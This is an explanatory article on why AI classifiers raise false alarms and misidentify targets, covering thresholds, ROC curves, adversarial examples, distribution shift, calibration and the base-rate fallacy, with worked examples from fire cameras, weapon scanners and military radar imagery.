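# False alarms and misidentified targets from oversensitive AI classifiers

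## What does it mean for a classifier to be too sensitive?

A classifier is a computer model that scores an input, such as a camera image, a radar return or a hospital patient's vital signs, for each category in a list. Those scores are then used to make a decision. Engineers usually train modern classifiers on labelled examples rather than writing the rules by hand. Security firms, armies, carmakers and hospitals use them to watch for rare dangers, such as a gun in a school bag, a missile launch, a pedestrian in the road or the start of an infection. A false alarm occurs when the system signals a danger that isn't there, and a miss occurs when it fails to signal one that is. A misidentification puts a real object in the wrong category, as when a targeting system labels a civilian truck as a missile launcher.

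People often call a system with many false alarms "too sensitive", but the phrase covers two separate faults. The threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm, may be so low that many harmless inputs exceed it. Or the decision may be unstable, so that a change too small for a person to notice, such as shifting the picture by one pixel, switches the alarm on or off. An operator can correct the first fault by raising the threshold, but no threshold setting corrects the second.

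### From pixels to an alarm

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255. Slides for a Stanford computer vision course give the example of an image of 800 by 600 pixels with three colour values each, or 1.44 million numbers (Li and Adeli, 2023). To score a label, the simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Later slides from the same course use a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2 (Stanford CS231n, 2025). The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the constant is 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. Other weights give "cat" a score of −96.8. Modern image classifiers stack many layers of such sums with a simple non-linear step between them, and usually convert the final scores to values from 0 to 1.

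Suppose a hillside camera that watches for forest fires photographs a bank of fog. Its software is an object detector, a classifier that also marks where each object is in the image. It draws three boxes labelled "smoke", with scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. A fire watch needs one answer per image, so some rule has to merge the boxes. Sandireddy (2026) compared several such rules in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*. The standard rule takes the highest score, here 0.40. Another, the noisy-OR, combines the scores, so several weak boxes can produce a high one. Here it gives 1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.66. With a threshold of 0.5, the fog sets off the alarm under the noisy-OR but not under the standard rule.

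For an object detector, whether a score threshold of 0.5 is strict or lenient depends on the model and on the rule for merging boxes. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for beginners, describes a spam filter in which a score of 0.75 means a 75% likelihood of spam, but object detectors' scores are not guaranteed to be probabilities. Sandireddy ran two freely available fire detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, on the same 4,306 test images. At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images that contained fire or smoke, and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%.

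### Four outcomes and three rates

Classifiers make errors because harmless and dangerous inputs produce overlapping evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its made-up figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Fog and smoke also produce overlapping evidence. Any threshold within the overlap will misclassify some inputs.

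Each decision then has one of four outcomes. Here are invented counts for the hillside camera, from a test on 1,000 images of which 100 contain smoke:

| | Smoke present | No smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 correct alarms | 45 false alarms |
| No alarm | 10 misses | 855 correct silences |

Suppose a classifier screens 100 dangerous inputs and 900 harmless ones, and raises an alarm on 90 of the dangerous inputs and 45 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate is the share of real dangers that raise an alarm, which is 90 of 100, or 90%. Statisticians call this sensitivity, and machine-learning engineers call it recall. People who complain that a classifier is too sensitive are objecting to the false alarms that come with a high detection rate, not to the detection rate itself. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alarm, which is 45 of 900, or 5%. Alarm precision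 is the share of alarms that are real, which is 90 of 135, or about 67%.

The same 45 errors thus make up 5% of the harmless images and a third of the alarms, and a careless reader can confuse the two figures. Alarm precision also depends on how common the danger is. If smoke appeared in one image in 1,000 instead of one in ten, alarm precision would fall below 2% even if the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

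*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a weapon detector with 94.3% precision and 90.2% recall on 2,191 images not used in training. All but 444 of those images, about four in five, contained a weapon. Weapons are far rarer in school corridors, so the 94.3% gives little idea of what share of alarms there would be real.

### A low threshold, and the curve it moves along

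Lowering the hillside camera's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 might give 97 correct alarms, 3 misses, 180 false alarms and 720 correct silences on the 1,000 images (these counts are also invented). The detection rate rises from 90% to 97%, but the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20% and alarm precision drops to 35%. The model's weights and its score for each image stay the same.

A weapon scanner at a New York school shows this tradeoff. In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past the scanner, made by the American company Evolv, and someone used the knife to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought a complaint against Evolv over its advertising, this led to a 50% false alarm rate. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported from the FTC's court filing that this was double the earlier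 rate. The FTC's announcement does not define the rate, so the 50% might be a share of harmless visitors or a share of alarms.

Engineers plot the trade-off between detections and false alarms as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name from electronic signal detection theory. The vertical axis is the detection rate, the horizontal axis is the false-alarm rate, and each point shows the rates at one threshold. A very strict threshold sits near the bottom left, where the system almost never raises an alarm, and a very lenient one sits near the top right, where it almost always does. From left to right, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens. Swets and colleagues give an example from mammography. Suppose doctors order further tests when the estimated chance of cancer exceeds 5%, and this finds 80 of every 100 cancers but raises false alarms for 20 of every 100 healthy women.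 Lowering the threshold to 2% finds 95 of every 100 cancers but raises false alarms for 50 of every 100 healthy women.

Sandireddy measured how the threshold affects detections and false alarms in YOLOv8n, using the highest-score rule. At a threshold of 0.5, the model detected 82.7% of the fire and smoke images and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the others. At 0.25, it detected 95.7%, with false alarms on 2.4%. Most fire services would presumably accept less than two points more false alarms for 13 points more detection. Lowering the threshold enough to detect about 99%, however, raised false alarms to 9.2%. Even with the minimum score set at 0.001, the detector drew no box on images of a tiny fire on the horizon and a faint plume in haze, so no useful threshold would catch them.

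A better model raises the whole curve. When Sandireddy set each detector's threshold separately so that it missed about 5% of fires, YOLOv8n gave false alarms on 2.3% of harmless images and YOLOv5s on 1.4%. Changing YOLOv8n's threshold alone could not have reduced its false alarms to 1.4% without making it miss more fires. The area under the curve is a common summary of its height. Swets and colleagues explain this area as the chance that the system scores a random dangerous case higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect system gives 1. The two fire detectors reached 0.993 and 0.995.

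Swets and colleagues show that the best threshold depends on how common the danger is and on the harms and benefits of each outcome, so the curve alone can't determine whether a threshold is too low. The more harm a miss would do, the more false alarms are worth accepting. A smoke camera that raises two false alarms a week may have the right setting if a less sensitive one could miss a fire that burns down a town.

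### An unstable decision

The second fault shows up only when nearly identical inputs get different decisions. For example, two hillside cameras might shake slightly in the wind, so that successive frames differ by a single pixel. Camera A has a threshold of 0.25 and camera B has a threshold of 0.5. The scores below are invented.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A, fog | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
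| Camera A, smoke | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Camera B, fog | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Camera B, smoke | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

Camera A raises an alarm at every frame of fog, but its scores are steady. Raising its threshold to 0.5 would stop these false alarms and still catch every frame of smoke. Camera B gives a false alarm on only one foggy frame in four, but one pixel of movement raises its fog score from 0.08 to 0.91. A threshold high enough to prevent that false alarm would also miss the smoke in frame 2, while one low enough to catch the smoke in frame 3 would raise an alarm at every frame of fog. Moving the threshold changes which errors camera B makes, but doesn't make its scores any steadier.

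Some flipping is unavoidable and harmless. Any input whose score is close to the threshold has a small margin, the distance between the score and the threshold, so a trivial change can flip the decision. Camera B is faulty because a trivial change moves its score a long way. Its robustness, the amount an input can change before the decision does, is therefore poor.

Real image classifiers behave like this. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) altered test images by one pixel and gave them to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the worst setups, such as a shrunken photograph on a black background, the top category changed for nearly 30% of images. With ordinary cropping, it changed for 5% to 7% of images on most of the networks. To rule out near-ties as the explanation,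 Azulay and Weiss also measured how far the scores moved, and they show examples in which the right category's score collapses after a one-pixel shift. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) reports that all the main designs of the time for detectors, which draw boxes around objects, were also sensitive to one-pixel shifts.

An ordinary accuracy test can fail to show that a classifier is too sensitive. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) compared a standard image model with a version they had redesigned to resist shifts. The two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 70.4% and 70.5%. But after a random shift of the image, the standard model gave the same answer as before for 83.7% of images, and the redesigned one for 99.2%.

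Instability can push a classifier away from alarm as well as towards it. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. With one small recent model, Qwen3-VL-2B, shifting the image changed the answer in 6.2% of trials, and 16.8% of images had at least one shift that changed it. These changes made 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. On a separate test of whether an object is present in a picture, similar alterations could reduce false positives, because the models answered "yes" less readily. Larger models in the study were more accurate but no more stable. An alarm system with this fault will produce both false alarms and misses, so counting only the false alarms will understate the problem.

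### False alarm or misidentification

So far the camera has either raised an alarm or stayed silent. A misidentification requires a real object in the scene and at least two categories that the object could be assigned to. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for sorting the errors of object detectors, distinguishes the two kinds of error by overlap, which is the area that the detector's box and a labelled object's box share, divided by the total area they cover. If the detector's box overlaps every labelled object by 10% or less, the detector has found something where there is nothing, as when it reports fog as smoke. *TIDE* calls this a background error. If the box overlaps a labelled object by at least 50% but has the wrong category, as when a truck is reported as a launcher, *TIDE* calls it a classification error.

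Whether a false alarm counts as a classification error or a background error depends on what the labellers chose to mark. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (2026) applies the same scheme to microscope images of blood. Calling a white blood cell a parasite is a classification error if the labels include a category for white blood cells. If the labels mark only parasites, the same mistake is a background error, because the cell is a real object but has no label.

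Misidentifications don't fit neatly into the table of four outcomes. A truck labelled a launcher is both a false alarm for "launcher" and a miss for "truck", while a launcher labelled a truck is a miss with no alarm. An alarm can also be right when the category is wrong. Sandireddy counted an alarm as correct on any image with fire or smoke in it, whichever of the two the detector had named. The difference hardly matters to a fire brigade, but a battery commander's whole decision may depend on the category. A system can detect every vehicle on a road without one false alarm and still give a truck 0.46 for "truck" and 0.48 for "launcher".

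## Why can a small change in the input flip the decision?

The hillside camera's fog score jumped from 0.08 to 0.91 when the picture moved by one pixel. A near-tie between two scores is easy to flip, but it doesn't explain a jump that large. The simplest kind of classifier, a weighted sum of its inputs, shows how a tiny change can have such a large effect.

### Ten thousand tiny changes

Suppose a classifier takes a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 inputs, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. Each pixel has a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. A brightness change of 0.01 is two or three steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for most people to see. In the worst case, every pixel with a positive weight gets brighter by 0.01 and every pixel with a negative weight gets darker by 0.01. Each pixel then adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and all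 10,000 together add 1.0.

If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, most of the changes cancel out. The sum of n random steps typically grows with the square root of n, so the score moves by about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The worst-case change therefore moves the score 100 times as far as a random change of the same size. For a colour photograph of 1.44 million numbers, the ratio would be 1,200.

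The effect on the decision depends on the margin. This table shows what happens to images with different margins when every pixel changes by 0.01:

| Margin | Random changes | Worst-case change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Flip about 31% of images | Flips every image |
| 0.05 | Flip fewer than one in a million | Flips every image |
| 0.5 | Flip none in practice | Flips every image |
| 1.5 | Flip none in practice | Flips none |

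Changing n inputs by ε each, with weights of average size w, can move the score by ε × w × n. A worst-case change can therefore flip cases far from the threshold, while ordinary noise, such as the grain in a night-time photograph, mostly flips cases near it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this arithmetic to explain why image classifiers fail on deliberately altered pictures.

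Some everyday changes don't behave like a series of coin tosses, though. Moving a picture by one pixel barely alters how it looks, but at each sharp edge it swaps a dark value for a bright one, and neighbouring pixels change together. The numerical change is therefore large, and its effects needn't cancel. This is probably why Azulay and Weiss could flip labels with one-pixel shifts that they hadn't tuned to any network.

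### Margin divided by slope

In a deep network, the score isn't a linear function of the input, so the same change can affect the score a lot for one image and hardly at all for another. Let the Lipschitz constant L be the most the score can change per unit of change in the input, anywhere. If the input changes by d, the score changes by at most L × d. The score must change by at least its margin m to flip the decision, so no input change smaller than m/L can flip it.

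This bound is exact for the linear classifier. If d is the largest change to any single pixel, the maximum slope is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. For an image with a margin of 0.5, no change below 0.5/100 = 0.005 per pixel can flip the decision, but the worst-case change just above that size does.

When a classifier chooses among several categories, m is the top score minus the second-highest. A change in the input can lower the top score and raise the second at the same time, so the bound needs an extra factor. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), gives the bound as m/(L√2) when d is straight-line distance.

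A large margin therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, as the unstable hillside camera showed. Brau and colleagues point out that an ordinary network may have a larger margin than a carefully built one, yet a much smaller change in the input can erase it because the ordinary network's slope is steeper. A robust classifier can also be wrong. If it gives a fog bank a steady score of 0.9 for smoke, the bound only guarantees that small changes in the input won't correct the mistake.

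For most networks in use, the bound is too weak to help. Engineers can get an upper limit on L by multiplying the maximum slopes of the layers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) calculated limits between 2.75 and 11 for the slopes of the eight main layers of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. Their product is about 790,000, so even a margin of 1 would guarantee that the decision won't flip only for changes up to about a millionth. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a small limit would rule out small harmful changes, but a large limit doesn't prove that they exist.

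Many newer image models are transformers, which use attention layers. These layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so their slope has no upper limit and the bound gives no guarantee. Researchers can build networks with a known, small slope, which is one of the repairs discussed in a later section.

### Changes made on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term, took pictures that a network classified correctly and used a computer to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and picture they tried, the search found a change that worked and was hard to see. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The researchers also altered photographs of cars so that a car detector no longer recognised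 them, which in an alarm system would be a missed detection.

Tests on handwritten digits show the gap between random and worst-case changes. Three small networks made errors on about 2% of the original digits. Random noise of typical size 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, left the error rate between 2.2% and 2.6%. Changes of the same size, tuned to each network, raised the error rate to 100%. With random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the networks still got about half of them right.

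Changes tuned to one network also caused errors in others. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the digit collection. Changes tuned to a network trained on one half caused error rates of 5% to 8% in networks trained on the other half. Enlarging the changes to a typical size of 0.1 raised the error rates to between 22% and 50%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same size.

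Goodfellow and colleagues then replaced the slow search with a single step, which moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. On a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, this raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a high confidence threshold would have stopped few of those errors.

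More than a decade later, the problem is smaller but still unsolved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of models trained to resist altered images. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, its accuracy fell to 75.3%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 categories, the models were between 26% and 64% accurate under changes of up to 4 steps. Resistance also came with lower accuracy on ordinary images, where the ImageNet models averaged 8.5 percentage points below standard models of the same design.

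Even a classifier that resists small changes may draw its categories differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the strongest ImageNet models, which scored 42% to 62% under attack. They used a computer to generate 1,008 images that two of the models labelled differently, for instance as a lion and a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each model matched individual people's choices about half the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

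The first of those figures is weaker evidence against the models than it appears. Each image pits one model against another, so exactly one of the two agrees with any given person, and the four models' average has to be 50%. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. So these models share much, but not all, of human judgment about odd images.

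### Fog, blur and noise

Worst-case tests may exaggerate the danger to a smoke detector, because natural changes such as fog aren't designed to fool a classifier. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) proposed measuring average accuracy under changes that occur naturally. Their test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, including fog, snow, motion blur and sensor noise, each at five strengths. The rules discourage developers from training on the same kinds of damage.

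Errors on clean photographs fell from 43.5% with AlexNet to 23.9% with ResNet-50, a later network. ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on damaged photographs, about 77% of AlexNet's. But the increase in errors caused by damage was 105% of AlexNet's, so the newer network was more accurate in general without being any less fragile. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made sequences in which a photograph changed slightly from frame to frame. When the picture's size changed gradually, a smaller ResNet changed its top label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, or nearly five times over 30 steps.

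A defence that fails against worst-case changes to the input can still make a classifier more robust to everyday ones. Other researchers had already defeated one defence against adversarial examples when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it, but it still reduced label changes under everyday disturbances by about 40%.

ImageNet-C has since become too easy for the best models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained on huge collections of web pictures have already seen blur, fog and compression, so a good score no longer shows that a model can cope with unfamiliar distortions. They designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, then tested 58 vision models and compared them with 19 people in a laboratory. The models varied widely, but the best matched or outperformed the best people.

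Other recent models are still fragile in ways that are hard to predict by eye. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 freely available models that answer questions about pictures. On a test of visual understanding, making the pictures much darker reduced the average accuracy of nine of these models by only 1.6 percentage points, while mild glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, reduced it by 8.1. The worst distortions, which included recomputing the picture's pixels at another resolution, reduced accuracy by up to 34 points. Turning a picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 kinds of severe damage. However, most mild damage had little effect, and the models were fairly small, so larger ones may do better.

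An alarm system might resize every camera frame before classifying it. Saxena and colleagues' results suggest that resizing could affect the classifier's decision more than bad weather does, and a test on clean, correctly sized images wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Provoking false alarms in a car's network

Most research on adversarial examples counts all wrong labels together. For an alarm system, it matters whether an attacker can cause false alarms, misses or both. An attacker might want false alarms to trigger needless emergency measures or to make people stop trusting the system. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) measured both kinds of error in intrusion detectors for car networks.

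The small computers that control a car's engine, brakes and lights exchange messages over a shared network, the Controller Area Network. The messages carry no proof of who sent them, so researchers have trained classifiers to flag those that an intruder may have inserted. Hossain and Moriano used about 1.55 million messages recorded from a real car on a test rig, 3.2% of them malicious. They trained five classifiers, four based on decision trees and the fifth a small neural network. Before any tampering, the classifiers wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.2% of harmless messages and missed 11% to 25% of malicious ones.

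The researchers then altered the data in the messages by at most 1 or 5 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, keeping every message valid for the network. They tuned the changes to a neural network and tried the same changes on the tree-based detectors.

False alarms stayed rare. At worst, the neural network wrongly flagged 746 harmless messages, or 1.8%, in a set of recordings where it had previously raised no false alarms. Everywhere else the rate was 1.4% or lower. Misses rose far more. In one type of attack, which falsely switched on the reversing lights, the share of malicious messages that a decision tree missed rose from 1.8% to 95%.

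The neural network also missed all six altered messages in an attack on the engine temperature reading. This is weak evidence that the alterations caused the misses, because the sample is small and the network had already missed all 88 malicious messages of that type before anyone altered them.

Harmless messages made up about 97% of the training data, so the detectors may have learned to treat a message as harmless unless the evidence against it was strong. Harmless messages would then have large margins and malicious ones small margins. Hossain and Moriano suggest a similar explanation for the neural network. The finding may not apply to other detectors, because an earlier study they cite, by Aloraini and colleagues, reliably provoked false alarms in several models. Hossain and Moriano also didn't check whether the altered malicious messages would still have affected the car, so some of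 the attacks counted as missed might have been harmless.

### Learning the background instead of the vehicle

A classifier can also be fragile because it relies on the wrong cue. The best-known military example comes from MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of tanks, armoured personnel carriers and other ground vehicles, created by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Each vehicle sits in the centre of its image, surrounded by radar echoes from the ground. If the ground differs from one vehicle type to another, a classifier can learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle. It will then score well on test images from the same collection but fail when a tank stands in a different field.

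In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026) describe this as a common pitfall of MSTAR. They trained a model that lets researchers measure how much each pixel contributes to its decision. On the original images of eight vehicle types, the model was 99.05% accurate and relied mostly on the vehicle, so not every model trained on MSTAR makes this mistake.

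To test how a false cue affects accuracy, researchers added a faint pattern to the background of every image, using a different pattern for each vehicle type and leaving the vehicles unchanged. The difference was barely visible. A model trained on these images was 99.86% accurate on test images with the patterns, but only 82.18% accurate on the original test images. Changing a single background pixel instead had a smaller effect, with 99.3% accuracy when the pixel was changed and 92.68% when it was not.

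In both experiments, the model with the false cue scored higher on its test than the one without it. Someone who had only the altered images could not have told from the accuracy figures that anything was wrong. The planted patterns were far more regular than real ground echoes, so the size of the drop doesn't show how badly ordinary MSTAR models would fail in the field.

A wrong cue is especially dangerous for misidentification because it can affect many objects at once. If a model has learned that launchers stand on gravel, it could mistake any truck on gravel for a launcher.

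### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

Moving from one kind of ground to another is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In the kind that Li and colleagues studied, the inputs change but the correct answers stay the same. For example, a blurred photo of a dog should still be classified as a dog. Changes in season, camera model, viewing angle and local vehicles can all cause this kind of shift. The US Air Force had this problem when it tested a missile-recognition program on images taken from a new angle.

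Operators might hope that a classifier will be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. They can rely on its confidence only if it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated smoke detector is 90% confident that each of 1,000 images contains smoke, about 900 of them do.

Calibration holds only for the mix of inputs it was tested on. A smoke detector calibrated in summer could mistake fog for smoke with 90% confidence every winter morning and be wrong every time. Good calibration also doesn't require high accuracy. A detector that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

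Networks can be very confident on unfamiliar inputs because of how they compute their answers. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) compares training to fitting a curve through a set of points. Points that are close together constrain the curve. In a wide gap between points, the curve can go almost anywhere, but it still has a value at every position. Similarly, a network gives every input a score, even an input unlike anything in its training data, and the score doesn't show that it is a guess.

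The last step of the calculation can turn a guess about an unfamiliar input into near-certainty. A common formula converts a score s into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−s), so a score of 2 becomes 88% and a score of 10 becomes 99.995%. In a linear classifier, an input five times as far past the threshold gets five times the score, so its confidence rises even if no training example was anywhere near it.

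A fixed list of categories makes the problem worse. If a classifier must divide 100% of its confidence between "truck" and "launcher", it has to label a combine harvester as one or the other. The harvester may resemble a launcher only slightly, but if it resembles a truck even less, "launcher" can receive nearly all the confidence.

*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) measured the problem in four models that answer questions using pictures and documents. On clean inputs, they were 92.5% to 94.2% accurate. With blurred pictures and misleading documents, their accuracy fell to between 41% and 60%, and their calibration error was between 0.156 and 0.303. Calibration error is usually the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, so 0.303 means a gap of about 30 percentage points. The models were small, and the test didn't separate the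 effect of blur on calibration from that of misleading documents.

### Why are trained networks so easy to tip?

If a small change in the input flips a decision with a large margin, the classifier's score must be steep somewhere near that input. Researchers disagree about why training produces such steep scores. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical study, still describes the earlier accounts as attempts to explain the phenomenon. More than one of these accounts could be correct.

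One explanation is that classifiers take so many inputs that tiny changes to each can add up, as the 10,000-pixel example shows. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this also happens in deep networks because they behave enough like linear classifiers. Two facts support their view: their single-step method works on deep networks, and linear classifiers have the same weakness. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a geometric version of this explanation, a proof that for some simple kinds of data with d inputs, any classifier that makes errors can be tipped by changes of a size proportional to 1/√d, so the change needed shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

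*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account. Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions and behave linearly only within each one. If the account were strictly right, a picture and its altered version should lie in the same region. The paper found that they didn't, and that moving in the direction of the tuned change crossed more region boundaries than moving in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the account, but thousands of small changes could still add up across several regions.

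Another possible explanation is that the networks respond to real but fragile patterns. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, including faint textures that people ignore. A small change can erase such a texture or replace it with that of another category. If networks trained on different data learn the same faint patterns, this would explain why an image altered to fool one can also fool another. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) notes that the effect also carries over between networks of different designs.

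The planted MSTAR patterns show that a model will use a nearly invisible cue if it predicts the label. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) provides more direct evidence. For a single picture, the researchers collected the changes that fooled many different networks and averaged them. The parts that looked like noise cancelled out and recognisable shapes emerged, including a frog in one case. So at least some tuned changes contain traces of the wrong category, though the researchers acknowledge that there may also be other causes. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the patterns mean nothing to people, since people could recognise the frog.

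The networks may also have seen too few examples. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a proof that, for some simple models, worst-case robustness needs a much larger training set than ordinary accuracy does, and that the extra amount grows with the number of inputs. A network could then do well on ordinary tests long before it had enough data to be stable.

The history of ImageNet-C supports this account for everyday damage, because models coped much better with blur and fog once their training data contained a lot of both. But the models that Saxena and colleagues tested come from the same era of huge training sets, and mild glass blur still lowered their scores by eight points. For worst-case changes, the evidence is mostly theoretical. The proofs concern models far simpler than an image classifier, and they don't show how many photographs a stable smoke detector would need.

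## Why are most alarms false even when the classifier is accurate?

A stable classifier with a sensible threshold can raise mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Harmless inputs then so outnumber dangerous ones that wrongly flagging a small fraction of them produces more alarms than correctly flagging most of the dangerous ones.

### One armed person in 100,000

Suppose a scanner at the entrance to a large public building checks 10,000 people a day for guns. One person in 100,000 is armed. The scanner raises an alarm for 95% of armed people and 1% of unarmed people. All these figures are invented. Over 1,000 days, the scanner checks 10 million people:

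| | Armed | Unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 99,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,899,901 |

The guards get about 100 false alarms a day and a real one every ten or eleven days. Only 95 of the 100,094 alarms are real, or about one in 1,050.

The same calculation works for any scanner. Let π be the base rate, s the detection rate and q the false-alarm rate. The share of all people who are armed and set off the alarm is sπ, and the share who are unarmed and set it off is q(1 − π). Therefore:

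alarm precision = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Bayes' rule turns the chance of an alarm given a danger into the chance of a danger given an alarm, which here is 0.0000095 / (0.0000095 + 0.0099999), or about 0.095%.

Overall accuracy doesn't measure what share of alarms are false. The scanner classifies 99% of people correctly, but a scanner that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of them correctly.

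The invented base rate is close to a real one. The US Transportation Security Administration, or TSA (2025), reports that its airport checkpoints found 6,678 firearms in 2024, or one for every 135,383 travellers, and that about 94% of them were loaded. The count excludes any guns that the checkpoints missed. But many of the travellers caught with guns had presumably just forgotten them, so people planning an attack are rarer still.

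This table shows how the base rate affects a scanner with a 95% detection rate. The middle column assumes a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Base rate | Alarm precision | False-alarm rate at which half the alarms are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 10.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 0.095% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.0095% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.095% | 0.00095% |

For half the alarms at the building to be real, the scanner would have to wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 unarmed people, a rate roughly 1,000 times lower than 1%. Even catching every armed person would hardly help, because it would add just five real alarms in 1,000 days, and still only one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

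Current detectors can be far from such rates. Sandireddy's fire detectors wrongly flagged 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless images when set to miss about 5% of fires. Many of the harmless images resemble fire or smoke, so the rate on ordinary footage is probably lower, but when fires are rare, it would have to be far lower for most alarms to be real.

### The base-rate fallacy

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the classifier's accuracy and forget how rare the danger is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this idea to software that watches computers for break-ins and argued that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how useful it can be.

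Axelsson's longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

The paper's next example is a small site with a few dozen computers, which record 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, the security officer gets two real alarms and one false alarm a day, so about 66% of alarms are real. If the detection rate drops to 70%, that share falls only to 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection.

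Axelsson compared this target with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, while the best came close to the target. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was an assumption. A site under heavier attack could tolerate a higher false-alarm rate.

### How much stronger must the signal be?

It is easier to see what a detector needs if Bayes' rule is in terms of odds, as in Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*:

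odds that an alarm is real = (s/q) × π/(1 − π)

The likelihood ratio, s/q, is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a dangerous input than a harmless one. For the building's scanner it is 95. The odds that a visitor is armed are 1 to 99,999 before an alarm and 95 to 99,999 after one. The alarm is strong evidence, but the visitor is still almost certainly unarmed.

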